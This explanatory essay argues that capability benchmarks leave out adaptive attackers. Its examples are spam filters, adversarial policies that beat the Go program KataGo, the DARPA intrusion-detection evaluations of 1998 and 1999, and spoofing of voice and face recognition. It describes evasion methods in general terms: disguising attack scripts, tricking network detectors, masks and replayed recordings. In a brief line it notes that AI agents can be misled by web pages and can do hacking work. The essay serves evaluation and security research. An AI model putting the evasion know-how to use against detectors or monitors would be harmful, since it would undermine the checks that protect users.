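# Why capability benchmarks leave out adversarial conditions

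## What a capability benchmark measures and what an attacker changes

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare how well systems perform. Benchmarks exist for tasks such as transcribing speech, labelling photographs, answering questions about a text and repairing software. Researchers copy the methods that score well, and companies publish the scores when they announce products. Most benchmarks don't use test items chosen to make the system fail, but many of the systems are later used where people will try to make them fail. Spammers try to get past spam filters, impostors try to fool face-recognition gates, and an AI agent that reads web pages will eventually read one written to mislead it.

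Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into four parts: a problem that fixes what the system has to predict, a dataset split into a training set and a test set, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks the entries. MNIST, a benchmark from 1998, is a simple example. The problem is to name the digit in a small grey image of handwriting. The dataset has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. A system must not learn from the test images, since it could then score well by memorising them. The metric is the share of digits the system gets right. The leaderboard was a list that Yann LeCun, who helped make the dataset, kept on a personal website. The textbook chapter *Datasets* reproduces a copy from February 1999, in which the simplest method got 12% of the digits wrong and the best 0.7%. Current methods get about 99.87% right, and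 researchers regard the problem as solved.

### Where the format came from

Some parts of a benchmark, such as shared data and separate test data, are older than the benchmark as a whole. Around 1960, Highleyman and Kamentsky, two researchers at Bell Labs, had fifty people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the 1,800 characters on punch cards, and tried other laboratories' recognition methods on them. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) reports that one method with a published accuracy of 78.4% scored 19.6% on these cards. Highleyman then offered to mail the data to anyone who paid for copying and shipping. Bledsoe, one of the inventors of the low-scoring method, trained it on characters from forty of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten, which is probably the first documented split between training and test data.

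This became a standard way of running a field because of a lack of trust. In 1969 John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive, published a letter comparing speech-recognition researchers to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". According to *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's (2010) obituary of the IBM speech scientist, the letter scared most American laboratories off the general problem for more than a decade. Jelinek's group at IBM carried on, comparing algorithms on stable training and test sets with an automatic metric. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, and applied the same idea to competing research groups. Every site would have the same task, data and measure of success, and the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) would hand out the material. This became known as the common task method.

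*Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) set the rules for the first round. It specified 100 recorded sentences for each type of system, plus a live test in which visitors read sentences aloud at the two participating sites, Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN. The live speakers wore a noise-cancelling headset microphone in a conference room or computer lab, with no background speech. If a speaker coughed, rustled paper or badly garbled a sentence, the person running the test could throw out the attempt and ask for another. The rules prohibited tuning a system on the test sentences but let each site use its own scoring software. A standard scoring procedure came later.

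Each of these rules made sense for comparing systems. A cough that affected only one system would have distorted the comparison, and the machines already struggled with clean speech, getting through only three to five sentences in half an hour of live testing. There was also nothing yet for an attacker to target. But the rules also removed most of the ways a speaker or a room could make recognition harder. TIMIT, a speech dataset from the same programme, also excluded some speakers. Its makers recorded a few people with foreign accents or unusual speech or hearing, then left them off the published disc.

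The researchers grumbled that the constant testing took them back to kindergarten, but it worked. Liberman credits the method with lowering the barrier to entry and with giving funders yearly proof of gradual progress before there was a product to show. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that evaluation sections were unusual in their field's papers in the early 1990s but standard ten years later. (Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says that poor results in 1987 helped bring on a collapse in funding, whereas Liberman and Church both say that the collapse came first and that Wayne's tests brought the field out of it.) In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix brought the format to the general public, with a million-dollar prize and a leaderboard that contestants refreshed through the final hours.

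### One email under different conditions

Suppose a test for a spam filter includes an advertisement for counterfeit watches, which the filter should mark as spam.

A spam filter is working in a benign condition when nobody has chosen its inputs or surroundings to make it fail. This is the case when it is tested on unaltered messages from ordinary mailboxes. The spammers were probably trying to get past some filter, but they weren't targeting this one, and the test messages don't change in response to its behavior.

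A phone keyboard might garble the word "watches", a mailing list might add a footer, and a server might break the lines in odd places. These are natural perturbations, which are changes that happen without anyone intending harm.

In an adversarial condition, the sender changes the message to make the filter fail. They might swap some letters for lookalikes from another alphabet and paste in two paragraphs of a parish newsletter, because they have heard that filters judge messages by vocabulary. An adaptive attacker also studies the particular filter. This sender opens an account with the mail provider, sends it forty versions of the advertisement, notes which ones reach the inbox, and bases the next forty on those. When the provider retrains the filter, the sender starts again.

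How worried the provider should be depends on what the sender can do. Security researchers describe this in a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The watch seller wants the message to reach the inbox and still be legible enough to sell a watch, which limits how much they can change it. They know whether a trial message got through but have never seen the filter's code. They can alter the wording, the pictures and the sending address, and can send perhaps a thousand trials before the provider closes the account. If they had the code or could send a million trials, they would pose a different threat, and a filter that had blocked their messages before might no longer do so.

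### Average-case and worst-case scores

Write $s(x)$ for the system's score on item $x$, say 1 if the filter classifies the message correctly and 0 if it does not. The usual benchmark result is the average-case score, the mean over the $n$ test items as they come:

$$\text{average-case score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i)$$

(Freiesleben and Zezulka give the same formula with errors in place of scores.) For the worst-case score, let $A$ be the set of changes that the threat model allows, including the change that leaves the item alone. Replace each item by its most damaging allowed version and take the mean again:

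$$\text{worst-case score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a \in A} s(a(x_i))$$

Suppose a spam filter catches 95 of the 100 spam messages in a test set. Its average-case score is 0.95. If 60 of those 95 messages could each get through with some allowed rewriting, the same filter's worst-case score is 0.35.

Random noise is also a poor substitute for an attacker because the second formula takes a minimum. Suppose the sender can spell the advertisement in 200 ways, and only one gets past the filter. If a tester picks spellings at random, the filter will be right 99.5% of the time on that message. But a sender who can find the spelling that works will use only that one, so the filter's score will be 0.

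People care about the average-case score because they expect it to carry over: a filter that caught 95% of the test spam should catch about 95% of next month's. Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for this inference. The test set must be large and independent of the system, and its items must be independent draws from a single distribution, the same one that future inputs will come from. An attacker breaks this last assumption. Spammers see what the filter lets through and send more of it, so next month's mail depends on which filter is in use. The messages also aren't independent of one another, because a version that gets through once will be sent again in many copies. A bigger test set doesn't fix this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how the filter does on mail that wasn't written to get past this particular filter.

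### What a 1% failure rate means to someone who can try again

A filter that stops 99% of attacks sounds nearly finished. But an attacker usually needs only one success and can often have many goes. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1%, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^k$$

which comes to about 10% for ten attempts, 50% for 69, and 63% for 100. At 500 it is above 99%.

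Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. If a filter always gives the same answer to the same message, the 1% figure may mean that one advertisement in a hundred always gets through and the rest never do, in which case resending a rejected one doesn't help. The provider may also close the account after ten tries. But an attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next attempt, and after one success may be almost certain to succeed again. The formula therefore shows why a small percentage should be read with caution, but it is a poor forecast for any particular attacker, and finding out what a learning attacker can do requires building one.

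### Go programs and the opponents that beat them

The board game Go seems an unlikely place for an attacker to make a difference. Every game already has an opponent who is trying to win, and the best programs learn by playing huge numbers of games against themselves, so one would expect them to have found and fixed any weakness that is easy to exploit. KataGo, then the strongest freely available program, had beaten another program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all twenty of its games against four leading professionals.

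Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. Under their threat model, the attacker could make only legal moves. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not look inside the network, and KataGo stayed fixed throughout. The attacker trained by playing against KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving up to stronger ones, and it learned only from its own moves.

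Training the first attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early and so losing on points under the computer rules it was set to use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo with the program's usual search through possible continuations switched off. The team then added a rule that forbade such passes, and the attacker lost all of its next thousand games. They trained a second attacker against the repaired program, using 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chances stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

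The ring attack won 97.3% of a thousand games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, which the team estimates makes it much stronger than any human. When KataGo searched ten million positions a move, the attack still won 72% of games, though only fifty were played. At that setting, a single move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware.

The attacking program beats KataGo but loses to amateurs whom KataGo would easily defeat. Wang and colleagues treat those losses as part of the evidence, since a program that beat KataGo by playing better Go would just be a stronger program. Finding the attack took thousands of days of GPU time, but a person could then learn it from the game records. One of the team, a Go expert, did so and won more than 90% of games without computer help against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

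KataGo's developer responded quickly, and from December 2022 started 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker could not win one game in fifty, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move.

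Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was a set of later networks from KataGo's own programme, which by then had received far more of this training. The second was a defender trained over nine rounds in which it and an attacker took turns learning from each other. The third was a professional-level program built on a vision transformer, because some people blamed the weakness on the type of neural network that KataGo uses. Newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring.

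| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo with ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
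| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision-transformer program | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. Win rates are mostly lower than in 2022, attackers need more computing to reach them, and one new attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 positions a move won only 4% at 4,096. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this sort would make exploiting KataGo take too much computing to be practical, and the later results don't rule that out. But the experiments show that testing a network against a fixed attack reveals little about how it will do against a new one. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any attack that stays the same. The May 2023 network would have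 scored close to full marks on a test made up of the 2022 attacker's games, but the retrained attacker was winning nearly half its games against that network.

Nobody can compute a program's true worst case in a game with roughly $10^{172}$ positions, so a trained attacker shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as the result it gets. An attacker may fail because the program is sound or because the attacker is poor. Tseng and colleagues therefore settled for definitions of robustness that they could check: whether the program makes losing blunders that a human would not, how much computing it takes to train an attacker that beats it, and whether extra search during play saves it from losing.

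KataGo is still superhuman against the opponents it ordinarily meets. Its strength in ordinary play is an average over those opponents. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing and studying with the program since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness until 2022.

### The claim and its two parts

The claim that capability benchmarks leave out adversarial conditions has two parts, which need different evidence. The first is that, in the benchmarks a field relies on, nobody chose the inputs or surroundings to make the system fail. Anyone can check this by reading how a given benchmark was built, as with Pallett's headsets and repeated sentences.

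Benchmarks also leave out adversarial conditions systematically, meaning that people who work on different problems in different decades keep making the same omission for shared reasons. Those reasons might be that builders gain from high scores, that employing an attacker costs money, or that it is hard to get a stable score against an opponent who keeps changing. If the omission were an oversight, one good demonstration of an attack should soon lead the field to add an attacker to its main benchmark. If it is systematic, the main benchmark should stay much the same while work on attacks develops separately. Even a systematic omission need not be a mistake. In 1987 it was reasonable to find out whether a machine could recognise speech at all before asking whether anyone could stop it.

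An attacker here is someone who harms the system's user, as the watch seller does by getting past the filter. A company that trains its filter on the test messages is not an attacker in this sense. It inflates its score and misleads people who read the leaderboard, but it doesn't affect anybody's mail. Wayne's format guarded against this kind of cheating from the beginning, with held-out sentences and a ban on tuning to them, but it had no rule for a speaker who wanted the recogniser to fail.

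## Intrusion detection: the DARPA evaluations of 1998 and 1999

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a computer or a network and raises an alarm when it detects signs of an attack. A benchmark for such software has to include attacks. The first large one, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA in 1998 and 1999, included hundreds, some of them built to be hard to spot. But it tested detectors only on recordings of these attacks, so no attacker could find out what a detector had caught and try something else.

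Like DARPA's speech tests, the evaluations used shared training data, separate test data and a common scoring rule. *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (McHugh, 2000), a long critique of the evaluations, points out that the Lincoln team's background was in speech recognition. Intrusion detection had few earlier tests of its own to build on. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues) lists two earlier research tests, one from a university and one from IBM, each using four types of attack on a single victim machine.

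### An imitation air force base

The Lincoln team wanted real traffic, and first considered recording a working Air Force network while attacking a few of its machines. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems without Attacking your Friends* (Cunningham, Lippmann and colleagues, 1999) explains why they gave up on the idea. No commander wants a working network attacked, and the recordings would have exposed the base's emails, passwords and network layout to every recipient. The team also couldn't be sure that the traffic they labelled "normal" was free of real break-ins.

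The evaluators then considered removing the secrets from real recordings and adding attacks afterwards. Software would have had to do most of the removal, with people checking only samples, so some secrets might well have remained. Adding the attacks could also have left traces that revealed them. The remaining option was to simulate the whole base.

The team recorded traffic on a real base's network to learn which services people used and how heavily. It then built an isolated network with a router between two sides, one representing the fictional Eyrie Air Force Base and the other the internet. A few computers running a modified version of Linux simulated hundreds of workstations and thousands of outside machines. Scripts simulated managers answering mail, secretaries formatting memos, and programmers writing and compiling code. The simulation included mistyped passwords, about as often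 as people at the real base mistyped theirs.

The team launched attacks amid this traffic, most of them scripted, against a handful of real victim machines. There were four main kinds. A probe looks for vulnerable machines. A denial-of-service attack crashes or overloads a machine. In a remote-to-local attack, an outsider gets into a machine without having an account on it, and in a user-to-root attack, someone with an ordinary account gains administrator powers. Recorders saved all the network traffic, and some victim machines kept detailed logs.

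In 1998, six research groups tuned their detectors on seven weeks of these recordings with the attacks labelled. They then ran the detectors at their own sites on two more weeks of recordings without labels and sent back the results. The best detectors caught roughly 80% of the denial-of-service and remote-to-local attacks that had appeared in the training data, but fewer than 25% of the new ones in those categories.

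Lincoln therefore designed the 1999 round around new attacks. The lab added a Windows NT target, attackers inside the base and disguised versions of old attacks. It cut the training data to three weeks, two of them free of attacks, and included examples of only a few of the new types. Eight groups entered 18 systems, which faced more than 200 attacks of 58 types.

### Why false alarms count as much as detections

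A detector that raised an alarm at every connection would catch every attack, so a detection rate means little by itself. Many detectors give each suspicious event a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms. Lincoln Laboratory varied the threshold and plotted the detection rate against the number of false alarms per day.

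False alarms matter so much because attacks are rare. McHugh gives an example, which follows earlier work by Stefan Axelsson. Suppose that a detector makes a million decisions, that 20 of them concern real attacks, and that it catches all 20. Suppose also that it raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless events, which was the target DARPA had set. The chance that any given alarm is real is then

$$\frac{20}{20 + 0.001 \times 999{,}980} \approx 0.02$$

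Even with a detector that never misses an attack, an analyst would have to go through about fifty alarms to find one. If the million decisions represent one day with up to five real attacks, an analyst who can handle 100 alarms a day needs a false alarm rate of 0.0095% or lower, about a tenth of DARPA's target.

The 1999 scoring was generous to the detectors. An alarm had to give a date, a time, the victim's address and a score, and it counted as a detection if its time fell during the attack or within about a minute before or after it. Lincoln also scored each detector only on the attacks it was designed to detect.

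### What the detectors missed in 1999

Lincoln took the best detector in each category of attack and allowed it ten false alarms a day. On average these detectors caught 72% of the old attacks that the team had run without disguise, and 19% of the new ones. Ten types of attack got past every detector on every attempt:

| Attack | What it did | Kind | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ipsweep | Searched slowly for active machines | Disguised | 3 |
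| resetscan | Searched for active machines with connection-reset messages | Disguised | 1 |
| queso | Worked out which operating system a machine ran | New | 4 |
| selfping | Crashed a Solaris machine | New | 3 |
| warezclient | Downloaded pirated software from a file server | Old | 3 |
| ncftp | Ran commands on the victim through a flawed file-transfer program | New | 5 |
| snmpget | Reached the router through its management service | Old | 4 |
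| sshtrojan | Put a doctored remote-login server on a Linux machine | New | 3 |
| perl | Gave an ordinary user an administrator's powers | Disguised | 4 |
| sqlattack | Gained an administrator's powers to reach protected files | Disguised | 3 |

Most of the missed attacks have ordinary explanations. Some detectors did not look at the router's management service, so they could not have seen snmpget. Others had rules that reacted only to fast scans, though an intruder could learn much the same things by scanning slowly. Rules for the 1998 attacks often failed to match variants. McHugh adds that researchers had deliberately left out many known attack patterns because they had been told to work on algorithms, not complete coverage. A commercial version could have filled those gaps. The 19% figure is therefore a fair measure of the prototypes as they stood, but it probably understates what the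 same methods could have done with more work.

### One round of adaptation

Some of the 1999 attacks resembled those of an adaptive attacker. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes how the team redesigned user-to-root attacks from 1998 to get past that year's network-based detectors, which searched traffic for words that suggested an attack. The team encoded its attack scripts so that these words no longer appeared, spread an attack over several sessions, or hid it among screenfuls of junk text.

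The disguises worked against detectors that read network traffic. Detectors that read the Solaris victim's logs still caught the disguised attacks reliably, though the test included only a few. How hard an attack is to spot depends on the detector, so an attacker who wanted to evade the log-based detectors would have had to study them too.

Attackers in the benchmark could not adapt to the detectors being tested. The team had adapted its attacks to the detectors of 1998, then recorded them to test the detectors of 1999, so an attacker who was caught could not try a different attack. Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, note that the recordings were also a poor test of any detector that responds to an attack by changing the network, because it is hard to predict how the rest of the attack would have gone after the change.

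Ptacek and Newsham had already shown the effect of deliberate evasion in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998). They tested four popular commercial products, one of which was a network monitor that customers could turn into a detector. They used a single well-known attack on web servers, which all four products recognised when it was sent in the ordinary way. They then varied how the same attack travelled across the network.

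This can fool a detector because the detector only reads copies of the traffic and has to predict how the target machine will handle each piece. Different machines handle odd or damaged pieces differently. If the detector keeps a piece that the target throws away, or the other way round, they end up with different messages, so the target receives the attack while the detector reads something harmless.

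Ptacek and Newsham found that a skilled attacker could completely elude all four products they examined. Many of the flaws were minor and easy to fix, which they took as a sign that nobody had tested the products properly. Their results did not rank the products, so a buyer could not use them to choose one. They could run only some of the tests on one product, and they warned that the number of failures depended heavily on a few particular bugs and was no guide to overall quality.

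The Lincoln team knew this work and tried some of the same methods in 1999. Lippmann and colleagues report that limited time and the variety of victim machines ruled out extensive experiments, and they listed such attacks among topics for future work.

### McHugh's critique and the realism of the data

McHugh's complaints are mostly about whether Eyrie resembled a real network. He counts about 300 attacks in ten weeks of 1998 data (Lincoln's papers give nine weeks), in proportions that no real network would see. The data included 114 user-to-root attacks and only 64 probes, whereas real sites reported probes far more often than any other hostile activity. A system's overall detection rate therefore depended on a mix of attacks that the testers had chosen. Lincoln played down the overall rate at a meeting in 1999, but McHugh writes that the sponsor clearly "wanted a single metric for comparing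 systems and approaches".

The network also carried very little traffic. On the four training days that McHugh checked, average traffic ran between 8.8 and 51.4 kilobits per second. A single building at Portland State University with about 100 workstations averaged around 500 kilobits per second, and Eyrie was supposed to have hundreds of workstations. A busier network produces more harmless events that a detector can mistake for attacks. McHugh estimates that at megabit speeds there could be ten to a hundred times as many false alarms per day, so ten a day would become a hundred to a thousand. Lincoln itself considered a detector too expensive to run once false alarms went above hundreds a day.

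McHugh's most serious objection is that nobody had shown that the artificial traffic set off false alarms the way real traffic does. Real networks carry a lot of harmless junk, such as malformed messages and sudden floods from badly written software, and some of it looks like an attack. As far as he could tell from the published record, Lincoln Laboratory had not considered including such traffic.

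Lincoln had a partial answer. The traffic volume matched what the team had measured at one base in early 1998, and Lippmann and colleagues say they worded mail and other text to produce about as many false alarms as the Air Force's own detector gave in real use. That detector looked for keywords, so the match is weak evidence about detectors that work differently. Lippmann and colleagues also accept that the false alarm rates might not hold at any working site. Later evidence supported McHugh. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory evaluation data*, found quirks of the simulation that could help a detector pick out attacks with artificially few false alarms. When they mixed in real traffic from a university server, the five detection methods they tried caught fewer attacks, though for more believable reasons.

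The realism of the traffic is a separate issue from the missing opponent. If Lincoln had copied a busy base's traffic perfectly, including the junk, it would have answered McHugh, but its attackers still would not have reacted to anything. Ptacek and Newsham's test network carried no other traffic, so it was much less realistic than Eyrie and could not be used to measure everyday false alarms, but they were trying hard to get past the detector.

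The demand for a single metric bears on both problems. A single number is easiest to defend when every detector faces the same items. An opponent who adapts to each detector gives each one a different test, so a low score may mean either a weak detector or a more persistent opponent. McHugh also wanted less weight on a single number, though mainly because researchers could not learn from it why a detector had failed. He suggested working out variants of each attack and checking whether a detector's method could handle them in principle. He also proposed a facility to supply researchers with the latest attacks on demand. Either proposal would have kept the attacks fresher, but neither requires an attacker who responds to a particular detector.

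### From recorded attacks to rows in a table

After two rounds, Lincoln planned to spend 2000 helping developers improve their detectors. It also built a kit that let laboratories run background traffic and scripted attacks live on their own networks instead of waiting for the next recording. The recordings spread more widely than the kit, and according to Haines and colleagues, more than 160 sites had downloaded them.

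In 1999 a data-mining conference used a simplified version of part of the 1998 data for a contest, the KDD Cup, which had 24 entrants. The organisers turned the network traffic into a table with one row of features for each connection, and entrants had to predict each row's label, which was either normal or a category of attack. Anyone with a machine-learning method could now work on intrusion detection without reading network traffic, and a great many people did. Iannacone and Bridges (2019), in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, report that some very simple methods did nearly as well as the winners. One of them gave each new row the label of the most similar row in the training data.

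The table moved the data even further from what an attacker controls. An attacker trying to evade a detector changes the traffic they send, but that traffic must still break into the machine. A researcher who changes numbers in a row of the table has no guarantee that any real traffic would produce them, or that such traffic would still carry out the attack.

A later result shows how much the scores depended on the attacks staying the same. Iannacone and Bridges describe work by Sabhnani and Serpen, who found that no machine-learning method could learn to recognise the contest's user-to-root and remote-to-local attacks, because the test set's attacks differed too much from the training set's. When Sabhnani and Serpen pooled the two sets and divided them again at random, the same methods did far better. Pooling restored the assumption that test and training items come from the same distribution,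 an assumption that a real attacker breaks.

Other researchers released a cleaned-up version, NSL-KDD, with fewer duplicate rows and a better balance between types of attack. It did nothing about the age of the attacks. By 2019, Iannacone and Bridges write, both the attacks and the normal traffic had stopped resembling those on modern networks, yet the field had not agreed on a general benchmark to replace them. (A later survey by Arp and others found that unsuitable data and other flaws of evaluation were still common in security papers.)

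Computer security has used live opponents, but mostly outside detector benchmarks. Organisations hire people to break into their systems, and students compete in exercises where one team attacks and another defends. Iannacone and Bridges treat the scoring of such exercises as a separate line of research that developed more or less independently of detector benchmarks. Scores are based on things like how long a server was down or how many records the attackers stole. Hired testers usually deliver a list of weaknesses, which is useful to the client but doesn't include a score that can be compared with others.

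### The case for putting evasion second

By 2010 researchers had published many papers on detectors that learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it, but hardly anyone ran such a detector on a working network. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) tried to explain why. Machine learning works best, they argued, when it can match new items to things it has seen many times, but a detector of new attacks has to find things it has never seen. Its mistakes are also more harmful than a bookshop's bad recommendation, because a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Normal traffic varies so much that unusual events turn up constantly, and a detector that only flags them leaves the analyst to work out which are dangerous. Sommer and Paxson also considered the DARPA and KDD data, by then a decade old, inadequate for any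 current study.

Sommer and Paxson accept that having an adversary sets intrusion detection apart from most other uses of machine learning, but they advise researchers to deal with the other problems on this list before evasion. Working out how to fool a particular detector takes time and skill, and most attackers do not pick a victim. They try the same attack on huge numbers of machines and break into whichever ones are vulnerable. So on many networks, an attacker is unlikely to study the detector and design an attack to evade it.

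The DARPA results give this argument considerable support. The 1999 detectors missed four out of five new attacks, and the attackers made no effort to hide most of those attacks. An intruder has no reason to study a detector that would miss the attack anyway, or one that produces fifty alarms for every real attack, because its owner will probably stop reading them. Testing either kind of detector against a clever opponent would mostly confirm that it was not ready for use.

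The argument rests on what evasion costs an attacker and what it brings in, and a rough formula makes this easier to see. Suppose that $N$ networks use the same detector, that a way round it raises the chance of a successful break-in by $\Delta$, that each break-in is worth $G$, and that finding the way round costs $C$. Evasion pays when

$$N \times \Delta \times G > C$$

In the setting Sommer and Paxson described, $C$ was high and $G$ was usually small, since one more hijacked computer is worth little to someone who already has thousands.

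Both have changed since. Ransomware gangs, which encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment, can now get millions of dollars from one victim. After breaking into a network, they often explore it and switch off its security software before they encrypt anything. Evasion also gets easier once somebody has built a tool for it. Ptacek and Newsham intended to release their test scripts so others could check detectors, and attackers share tools too. AI systems can now do part of this work, and benchmarks measure their hacking ability.

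Targeted and indiscriminate attacks have also become harder to tell apart. In an attack discovered in 2020, intruders hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software. About 18,000 organisations received the update, and the intruders followed up on only a small fraction of them. The code waited for up to two weeks before doing anything and checked which security products were running on the machine, so even organisations that nobody had singled out in advance received code written to avoid detection.

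Many attackers still behave as Sommer and Paxson described, trying old flaws and stolen passwords on every address they can find. A small firm with a noisy detector would do well to follow their advice and fix the noise first. But they tied that advice to the network's threat model, and DARPA was paying for detectors to protect military networks. Capable attackers deliberately target air force bases, and the Lincoln team added its disguised attacks in 1999 with such attackers in mind. An attacker who studied the detector was therefore one of the main threats to Eyrie.

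## Voice and face recognition: impostors who make no effort

Unlike the attackers in the DARPA recordings, who were trying to break in, the impostors in standard tests of voice and face recognition make no attempt to fool the system.

A biometric system checks who someone is from their body or behaviour. A bank might recognise a customer's voice on the phone, and a border gate might compare a traveller's face with their passport photograph. Standard tests measure how well these systems tell people apart when nobody is impersonating anyone.

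### How a biometric system is scored

The system compares a new sample with one that the person gave earlier, produces a similarity score, and accepts the person if the score reaches a threshold $T$. It can go wrong by accepting the wrong person (a false match) or by turning away the right one (a false non-match):

$$\text{FMR}(T) = \text{share of impostor comparisons that score } T \text{ or more}$$

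$$\text{FNMR}(T) = \text{share of genuine comparisons that score below } T$$

As with intrusion detectors, moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, so testers often fix one rate and compare systems on the other. NIST, the US standards institute, ranks face recognition algorithms by their false non-match rate at a set false match rate, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. Another common measure is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are the same. At that threshold, a system with an equal error rate of 5% turns away 5% of genuine users and lets in 5% of impostors.

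The false match rate depends on who the impostors are. *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) describes the usual kind, the zero-effort impostor, as someone who claims to be the victim, offers their own voice and hopes the system mistakes it for the victim's. Most tests simply compare samples from different people, without anyone claiming to be someone else.

### Strangers paired at random

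Grother and Ngan (2017), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1*, report a NIST test on visa photographs of roughly 100,000 people. It had about ten thousand genuine comparisons and about ten billion impostor comparisons, which they call "fully zero-effort" because they paired people without regard to sex or age. An impostor in this test could be a small boy compared with an elderly woman. Pairing everyone with everyone costs little, and it produces enough comparisons to measure false match rates below one in a million. No team of human attackers could supply ten billion attempts. (A later NIST annex uses the same definition for 195 billion comparisons.)

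A thief with no skill at disguise could still have a better chance of a false match than a random stranger by choosing whose passport to steal. Grother and Ngan set one algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matched 0.1% of all impostor pairs. It wrongly matched about 3% of pairs in which both people were born in sub-Saharan Africa, and about 5% when they were also of the same sex. Grother and Ngan point out that such high rates would be a security weakness at a passport gate.

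NIST has also run speaker recognition evaluations since 1996. In the 2024 round, the system had to decide whether a given person was speaking in a recording. NIST (2024) set out the plan: recruits phoned friends and family in Tunisian Arabic, French or English, and also filmed themselves talking. The comparisons never crossed gender, which made them somewhat harder than NIST's random face pairs. The cost of a system's errors was

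$$P_{\text{miss}} + \beta \, P_{\text{false alarm}}$$

with $\beta$ set to 99 and then to 199, and the two results averaged. With $\beta$ at 99, wrongly accepting 1% of other speakers costs as much as missing 99% of the right ones. So the formula penalises false acceptance heavily, but none of the planned test conditions has a speaker imitating the target. Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, report that 11 teams took part. A follow-up by Singer, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, looked at the effects of language, recording source, length of speech and extra voices, and again attacks were not on the list.

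This is a reasonable test for someone searching a collection of phone calls for one speaker, since most callers don't know that their voices will be compared. NIST also says in its plan that the series should focus on core technology and stay simple enough to attract participants. A bank has a different problem, because some of its callers are trying to steal money.

### The same systems against people who try

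An impostor who makes an effort can play a recording of the victim, synthesize the victim's voice, or use voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's. To fool a camera, they can hold up a printed photograph or a screen, or wear a mask. These methods are technically called presentation attacks and often called spoofing.

*Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) describes an experiment in which a speaker recognition system had an equal error rate of 10% with ordinary impostors. When the researchers replaced every impostor sample with a converted voice, the rate rose to over 60%. An equal error rate above 50% means that the typical fake scored higher than the typical genuine recording. Another system, tested against a different conversion method, had a smaller increase, from 16% to 26%.

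Results for faces are often worse. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier studies, printed and replayed faces got past recognition systems more than 90% of the time, with few exceptions. The systems that were better at recognising genuine users also seemed easier to fool. This makes sense, because a good recogniser can match a face despite blur or bad light, and a printed photograph is a slightly degraded picture of the right face. Replayed voices can be less effective. In *Multilingual Audio-Visual Smartphone Dataset And Evaluation* (2021), 97% of replayed faces matched the victim, but only 26% of replayed voices did.

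A stricter threshold sometimes helps against deliberate impostors. Ibsen and colleagues describe a test of custom silicone masks on two commercial face systems. At a threshold that let in 0.1% of ordinary impostors, up to 28% of the mask attempts succeeded. At a threshold that let in 0.01%, the systems stopped the masks. A stricter threshold won't work against a good photograph of the victim, which may score as high as the victim does.

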